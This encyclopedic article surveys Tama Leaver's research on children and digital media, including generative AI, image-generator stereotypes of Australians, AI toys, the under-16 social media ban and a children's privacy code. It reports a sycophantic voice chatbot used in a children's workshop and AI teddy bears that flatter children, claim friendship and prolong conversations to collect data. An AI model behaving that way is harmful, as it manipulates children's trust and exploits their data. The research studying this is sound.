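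Leaver and Nansen wanted to avoid a moral panic, and several of the seven articles do not support a simple warning to parents. Elisabetta Locatelli found that breastfeeding photographs on Instagram could empower mothers and help make breastfeeding more accepted, though each mother also decided how much of her baby to show. In Charlotte Chalklen's study of Australian mothers on Facebook, the most active users shared more but also took more care over their friends lists and content.

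Abidin's article in the issue was about families who make a business of their children's appearances. She called their approach "calibrated amateurism" and identified four ways it deflects concern about child labour. Parents stress that the children are having fun, and appear to give them control of one channel. They treat leaving a child out of filming as a punishment, which implies that the child wants to take part. They also show dull daily routines, so that the children seem like any others. Abidin found that viewers usually admired these families and seldom asked whether the children had a choice or were paid.

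Leaver and Abidin presented joint research in 2017 and 2018 on children who became famous through viral videos and then moved between YouTube and television. In an article for *The Conversation*, they objected that profit-making channels revealed little about working conditions for children or whether the children received any money. They called for rules to make children's participation transparent and put their well-being first. With A. Ruiz-Gomez, they later studied a doll and app called Nancy YouTuber, which encouraged children to see themselves as future influencers.

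The largest of these collaborations was *The Routledge Companion to Digital Media and Children* (2020), which Leaver edited with Lelia Green, Donell Holloway, Kylie Stevenson and Leslie Haddon. It has 54 chapters and just over 560 pages. Leaver dates the ebook to October 2020 and the printed edition to late November, although library records give 2021. The book covers the benefits and dangers of digital media, including education, children's rights and cyberbullying.

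Leaver's own chapter, *Balancing Privacy* (2021), was about sharenting, parents' sharing of images of and information about their children online. He argued that protecting a child's privacy often falls to new parents who may be poorly prepared for it. They must deal with apps, platforms and wearables at the same time, and many of their role models are influencers whose income depends on showing their children. He weighed the resulting problems against a child's right to privacy and, "perhaps", a right to be forgotten.

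The right to be forgotten comes from a European Court of Justice ruling against Google, and European data protection law now includes a right to erasure. Haley (2020), in *Sharenting and the (Potential) Right to Be Forgotten*, proposed applying the right to be forgotten to sharenting. Parents would remain free to post, but a child could ask search engines to remove links to particular pages from results for the child's name. The remedy is modest because the pages themselves would stay online. It also comes late for a child whose classmates have already found the photographs, and it would not affect readings a wearable has sent to its manufacturer.

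*Sharenting in whose interests* (2017), a London School of Economics blog post, gave parents a larger role. The post argued that the law could regulate at the margins, but that parents were best placed to balance their children's privacy against their own interest in telling family stories. It also accepted that even well-meaning parents lack guidance and that children cannot opt out. Leaver describes the problem in a similar way, and the disagreement is mainly about how much to leave to parents. That debate has continued in law journals, where Whelan (2026), in *Health Sharenting and a Child's Right to Privacy*, asked what limits should apply when parents post intimate details of their children's lives and how anyone could enforce them.

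## The Digital Child centre and research on generative AI, 2020 to 2026

Much of Leaver's recent work on children is part of the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child. The Australian government funds the centre through the council, according to the centre's *About the Digital Child*. Queensland University of Technology (QUT) runs it with five partner universities: Curtin, Deakin, Edith Cowan, Queensland and Wollongong. QUT professor Susan Danby directs the centre.

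Leaver says the centre launched in 2020, but its *Digital Child Strategic Plan* covers 2021 to 2027, and the University of Queensland's *ARC Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child* gives 2021 to 2028. The grant number appears to belong to the council's 2020 funding round, so the centre probably won the grant in 2020 and began work in 2021. The later end date may reflect an extension.

The centre has three research programs. Healthy Child studies the effects of digital technology on children's health, and Educated Child studies its use in learning. Connected Child weighs children's access to knowledge and social contact against the risks of surveillance and lost privacy. Leaver is a chief investigator in the Connected and Educated programs, according to the centre's *Professor Tama Leaver*. He focuses there on how companies and others collect data on children, combine it and turn it into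 something of value. This work continues his earlier research on intimate surveillance.

He is also one of five investigators, with Michael Dezuanni, Julian Sefton-Green, Sue Bennett and Luci Pangrazio, on a project led from QUT that began in September 2021. The project studies the technology and media available to Australian children up to age eight, according to QUT's *Mapping the Australian Children's Internet*. The team treats the children's internet as an industry with owners and regulators as well as a collection of things to watch and play, so it analyses companies and policy and interviews people who work in the field.

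Leaver also leads the Representations project and the Generative AI and Children project. He and a colleague gave two talks on the same day in February 2025, one on digital technology in the Australian cartoon *Bluey* and the other on how generative AI "imagines" families. The topics suggest that the two projects overlap closely.

AI has become more important across the centre. When the Australian Research Council reviewed the centre in November 2024, the review panel asked for a clearer account of AI's role in its research programs. The centre replied in its *Digital Child Annual Report 2025*, listing creativity and new learning tools among the opportunities, and bias, privacy and children's emotional attachment to AI among the risks. Leaver had been working on most of those risks for some time.

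### From ChatGPT to the nine challenges

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By February 2, 2023, Leaver was on the radio discussing a ban on it in Western Australia's state schools. He has written nearly all his research on generative AI with Suzanne Srdarov, a research fellow in media and cultural studies at Curtin.

Their first article, *ChatGPT Isn't Magic* (2023), begins with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic. Leaver and Srdarov examined the public reaction to generative AI in the first half of 2023, including in Australian schools and among striking Hollywood workers. They argued that companies and journalists had presented the tools as utopian or dystopian, but hardly ever as ordinary. They wanted teachers to let students test, play with and criticise the tools, partly because students would encounter them later at work.

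In 2023, some of the people building generative AI signed public letters about its dangers, including one that called for a temporary halt to development. In the article, Leaver and Srdarov also argued that such letters fed the myth that existing tools were an early form of superintelligence, and that focusing on extremes drew attention away from more immediate problems. They were criticising how people talked about the risk, and did not address the technical problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Their criticism is fair when applied to a company that advertises its product by calling it dangerous, but Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter calling for a halt, was a university researcher and was not selling a chatbot. The criticism also can't settle whether the danger is real.

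The next few publications focused mainly on children. *Generative AI and children's digital futures* (Leaver and Srdarov, 2025) contrasted generative AI tools with the robots children know from films. Characters from *WALL·E* to *The Wild Robot* are lovable, make ethical choices and help others, although film-makers usually code them as white. Generative AI tools come from technology companies with commercial aims and bear little resemblance to these characters. The article cites Leaver's 2012 book for the point that people had known AI mainly through popular culture for half a century. Children who have grown up watching friendly robots therefore have some reason to expect a chatbot to be a friend.

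In June 2025 the pair published *Children and Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in Australia*, a report for the centre on nine challenges that generative AI poses for children. Leaver summarised the challenges for colleagues when he announced the report. Several concern the data and resources the tools use. Companies trained the tools on material taken without permission or payment, including Indigenous people's data, and biases in that material tend to reappear in the output. The tools also take in personal data, often without users being clearly told, and use more power and water than an ordinary search.

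Two of the challenges are more specific to children. Leaver and Srdarov use "agentic language" for wording that makes a tool sound aware of what it is saying, and they consider the effect stronger when the tool speaks aloud. Users may also form emotional bonds with AI companions, and younger users may do so more readily. The remaining challenges are about choice. Companies have built AI into so many services that it is hard to find online spaces without it, and some lessons teach children only how to use AI, not how to decide whether to use it. Leaver and Srdarov call the ability to make that decision critical AI literacy.

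The list is more useful as a research agenda than as a ranking. Copyright problems and environmental harm affect everyone, not only children, and the announcement does not measure how likely or serious each problem is for a child. The authors called for more research on all nine problems, including more listening to children about how they use the tools and how they would like to use them.

The most disputable claim in the centre's *Artificial intelligence and young children* is that generative AI has no intelligence. According to the report's summary, these tools are good at reproducing what probably comes next but make errors "because there is no understanding, no intelligence". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has argued instead that a system must understand some of a difficult text to predict its next word well. Results in 2026 make the claim about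 intelligence very hard to defend. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher had written it in 11 days, as Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In November, the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, was proved with the help of AI.

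Whether generative AI systems understand anything depends partly on what "understand" means, and mathematical results do not show that they have feelings or care about a child. Most of the report's practical warnings would apply even if chatbots were intelligent. An intelligent chatbot could still make mistakes, collect personal data and encourage a child to treat it as a friend, perhaps more effectively than an unintelligent one.

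### How image generators depict Australians

The pair's most substantial empirical study is "Generative Imaginaries of Australia", a 2025 chapter in an Oxford University Press collection. In May 2024 they entered 55 short text prompts into five image generators: Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney. They used the default settings and kept the first image or images each tool returned, about 700 in total. Some tools refused some prompts, more often when the prompt included "child" or "children".

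They used short prompts, such as "an Australian mother", so that details like skin colour and setting would come from the tools' defaults. The typical image of a mother showed a white, blonde woman holding a baby in a quiet domestic scene. Fathers were also white but more often outdoors, and some held animals instead of children, including one with an iguana, which is not native to Australia. No tool showed an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander mother unless the prompt specified one.

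The clearest comparison came from two prompts about houses. Meta AI depicted "an Australian's house" as a suburban brick home with a garden and a pool, and "an Aboriginal Australian's house" as a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front. The prompts differed only in the word "Aboriginal", so the contrast is hard to attribute to anything but what the tool associated with that word.

Leaver, Third and colleagues (2025) reported the same tendency in images of children in *Rupturing Digital Childhoods and Parenting in Australia?*, a conference summary of the project. The tools defaulted to white, Western children for both "a child" and "an innocent child". The researchers concluded that the tools are not inherently racist, but that their training data and operation produce results that ordinary users would probably see as racist.

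Adobe Firefly's images of Australian mothers all showed Asian women, sometimes with no visible sign of motherhood. This exception complicates the explanation from training data, because the other tools' default was evidently avoidable and a company's design choices can change who appears. Firefly's images were still no more representative of Australian mothers than the other tools' images.

The method reveals defaults well, but it can't show what a tool would produce for a user who wrote a detailed prompt or asked for another attempt. The researchers also couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so they had to infer the causes from the images. Children who see such pictures repeatedly may plausibly absorb a narrow idea of who counts as Australian, but the researchers did not study viewers.

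All five tools have also changed since May 2024, so the results are not evidence about the image generators of late 2026. Leaver and Srdarov partly addressed this limitation in August 2025, when they tried the two house prompts on ChatGPT just after the release of GPT-5. It drew a realistic suburban brick home for the first prompt and a cartoonish hut in the outback for the second. Two images are too few to show how often this happened, but they show that a newer model could still produce the stereotype.

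In September 2025, Leaver presented the findings to a general audience in a Curtin University public talk, *Can ChatGPT be trusted with our kids?* Curtin gave him and Srdarov a research award for the chapter and also named him its most prolific commentator of the year.

### Talking machines for young children

In 2026 Leaver's work moved towards AI that speaks. In March the Digital Child centre, QUT's GenAI Lab and ADM+S, another national research centre, which studies automated decision-making, announced a pilot project on voice chatbots for children aged six to nine. Henry Fraser of QUT leads the project, and Leaver, Danby and Srdarov are on the team.

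The pilot dealt with sycophancy, the tendency of some AI systems to agree with users instead of giving an accurate or critical answer. The ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics with a voice AI chatbot* (2026) describes a game in which children put questions, ideas and ethical dilemmas to different voice chatbots, including one that always agrees and another that responds more carefully. In the first workshop, children compared the two, suggested better responses and thought about how to explain chatbots to other children.

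The children learn about the technology by testing it, which is close to what Leaver and Srdarov asked of schools in 2023. Hearing the flattering bot and the careful one answer the same question also teaches them something a warning cannot. The announcement contains no results on what the children learned or whether they became more sceptical of chatbots outside the workshop.

AI toys give these questions some urgency, because companies sell them for children as young as three. In *Chatbot teddies for three‑year‑olds?*, published by June 2026, Leaver, Katrin Langton (a researcher at Deakin University) and Srdarov described an evaluation of six AI teddy bears and other toys over several months. They wrote that the article drew on "our new report", so Leaver evidently contributed to that report, though the article does not specify how they divided the work.

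One of the toys, ChattyBear, opens every conversation with "Hello, my buddy!" The researchers were concerned that a toy which flatters a child and claims to be a real friend leads the child to trust it more than they should. Marketers also advertise "endless conversations". Unlike a story, a chatbot can always continue, which makes it harder for a child to learn when to stop. The longer the child talks, the more data the toy can collect. A child may tell a bear things in confidence, and most of the terms of use allow the company to keep or use what the child says, possibly to train another model.

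The researchers also described how the harm might grow. A child who spends time with the toy instead of with people could get less practice at friendship. Human company could then become more difficult and the undemanding toy more attractive, leaving the child lonelier. They acknowledged that there is little evidence for this yet. Their own study evaluated toys, so it is much better evidence of how the toys behave than of how they affect children's development.

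Independent research supports some of the concern. University of Cambridge researchers studied AI toys and young children, focusing on areas of high socio-economic disadvantage. They found that a toy could misread a child's emotions or respond inappropriately, leaving the child without comfort, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. They recommended clearer regulation and labels to help families judge the toys. They too found that hardly anyone had studied the effects on early development.

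In the toys article, Leaver and his co-authors also cite an estimate that nearly four in five children aged 10 to 17 have tried an AI assistant or companion. The age range matches that of *Talking to machines*, a survey of 1,950 Australian children by eSafety, the national online safety regulator. An assistant may be no more than a homework tool, so the estimate does not show that 80% have an artificial friend. The estimate also leaves out the much younger children for whom companies make the toys.

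Leaver and his co-authors did not call for a ban on AI toys. They thought a child might well have fun playing with one alongside a parent, and that manufacturers could reduce the risk by making the toys seem less human. They doubted that many would do so voluntarily, because companies profit from long and intense use.

### The under-16 ban and the children's privacy code

Leaver takes a similar view of social media, which led him to disagree with Australia's best-known policy on children and technology. Since December 10, 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. The law initially covered ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but not messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox. Children who get around the ban do not break the law, because the duty falls entirely on the platforms.

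The government argues that the ban protects young people's mental health. Eve Ashcroft, a 14-year-old who lost access under the ban and disagreed with it, reported in *A social media ban won't save us from harms online* that the government believes the risks of social media, including cyberbullying, harmful content and online predators, outweigh the benefits. Supporters also argued that the ban would be worthwhile if it saved one life, according to KSL's *Bullies have moved online*. Some of the most prominent supporters were parents who believed that online bullying had led to their child's suicide.

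In *Australia's social media ban won't stop cyberbullying*, Leaver replied that bullying is a social problem, usually among children who already know each other. Bullies who lose Instagram can move to WhatsApp or Discord, where other people are less likely to see the bullying. He also noted that under-16s could still watch public YouTube videos without an account, so the law does not cut them off from everything on the platforms. He conceded one benefit, that the ban might start conversations between children and adults they trust.

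The displacement argument is a strong reason to doubt that the ban will end cyberbullying, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will reduce it. Some bullying depends on a large audience or on strangers joining in, and a private chat offers less of both. Leaver thought the ban might not reduce bullying significantly, but his article has no data on how much abuse moves elsewhere when a platform closes to children.

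Amanda Third, of Western Sydney University, made a more political objection in a separate paper for the 2025 conference panel where Leaver and Srdarov presented their image study. She called the debate "regulatory theatre", in which politicians and the media invoked an endangered "public child" while largely ignoring actual children. An election was approaching, News Corp's newspapers were campaigning for restrictions, and the government was in dispute with Meta and X. These pressures help explain why parliament passed the law so quickly in November 2024. But a government can adopt a good policy for electoral reasons, so they don't show that the law will fail.

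Experts were also largely sceptical before the vote. In a letter, more than 140 of them called a ban "blunt" and warned that it would remove companies' incentive to make their services safer for children. A parliamentary committee that had spent months examining social media did not recommend a ban.

Early evidence is mostly about compliance. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to children under 16. But one child can have several accounts and open new ones, so the total is not a count of children who left social media, and it is not evidence about bullying or mental health. Any effects on either will be difficult to isolate because the ban began nationwide on a single day, which leaves no similar group of Australian children for comparison.

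Leaver prefers protecting children within the digital world to keeping them out of it, a principle he and colleagues set out in a *Manifesto for a Better Children's Internet*. He was much more positive about the draft Children's Online Privacy Code, which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published in autumn 2026. He had previously worked on privacy law with Anna Bunn of Curtin Law School, with whom he wrote *Proposed Position Paper on Privacy Law Reforms* (2023).

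The draft code applies to most online services that children use, and to services for adults that hold children's data. Leaver (2026) noted in *Australia is tightening the rules on children's privacy* that it covers services ranging from educational platforms to infant tracking apps. A service could collect a child's data only for a clear and direct purpose, and keep it only as long as that purpose required. For anything more, the service would need explicit consent, and would have to request it without deceptive design and in words a child of the relevant age can understand. Children could also ask a service to delete their data.

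These rules address several problems raised in Leaver's research on infants. A right to deletion applies to the company that holds the data, including the maker of a wearable, unlike the search-engine remedy proposed for sharenting. According to the OAIC, the draft would also require services to notify children when other users, including their parents, were tracking their location. Parents could continue tracking after the child was notified.

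Leaver expected technology companies to resist the code because it conflicts with their habit of collecting and keeping as much data as possible. His main reservation was that it relies on parents to consent for children under 15. Parents may not know enough about the technology to decide well, and some of the children most at risk have no parent or carer they can easily turn to.

Langton's research gives some support to the first of these concerns. In 28 interviews conducted in 2021 and 2022, Australian parents of young children described private data as names, pictures and addresses, and feared above all that "bad people" would find them. They worried less about data collection by companies. Such parents could consider a consent request carefully and still overlook the main risk the code addresses. The limits on what companies may collect and keep are likely to protect more children than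 the consent rules, because they apply whether or not a parent understands the request. Public consultation closed on June 5, 2026, and the final code is due by December 10, exactly a year after the social media ban began.
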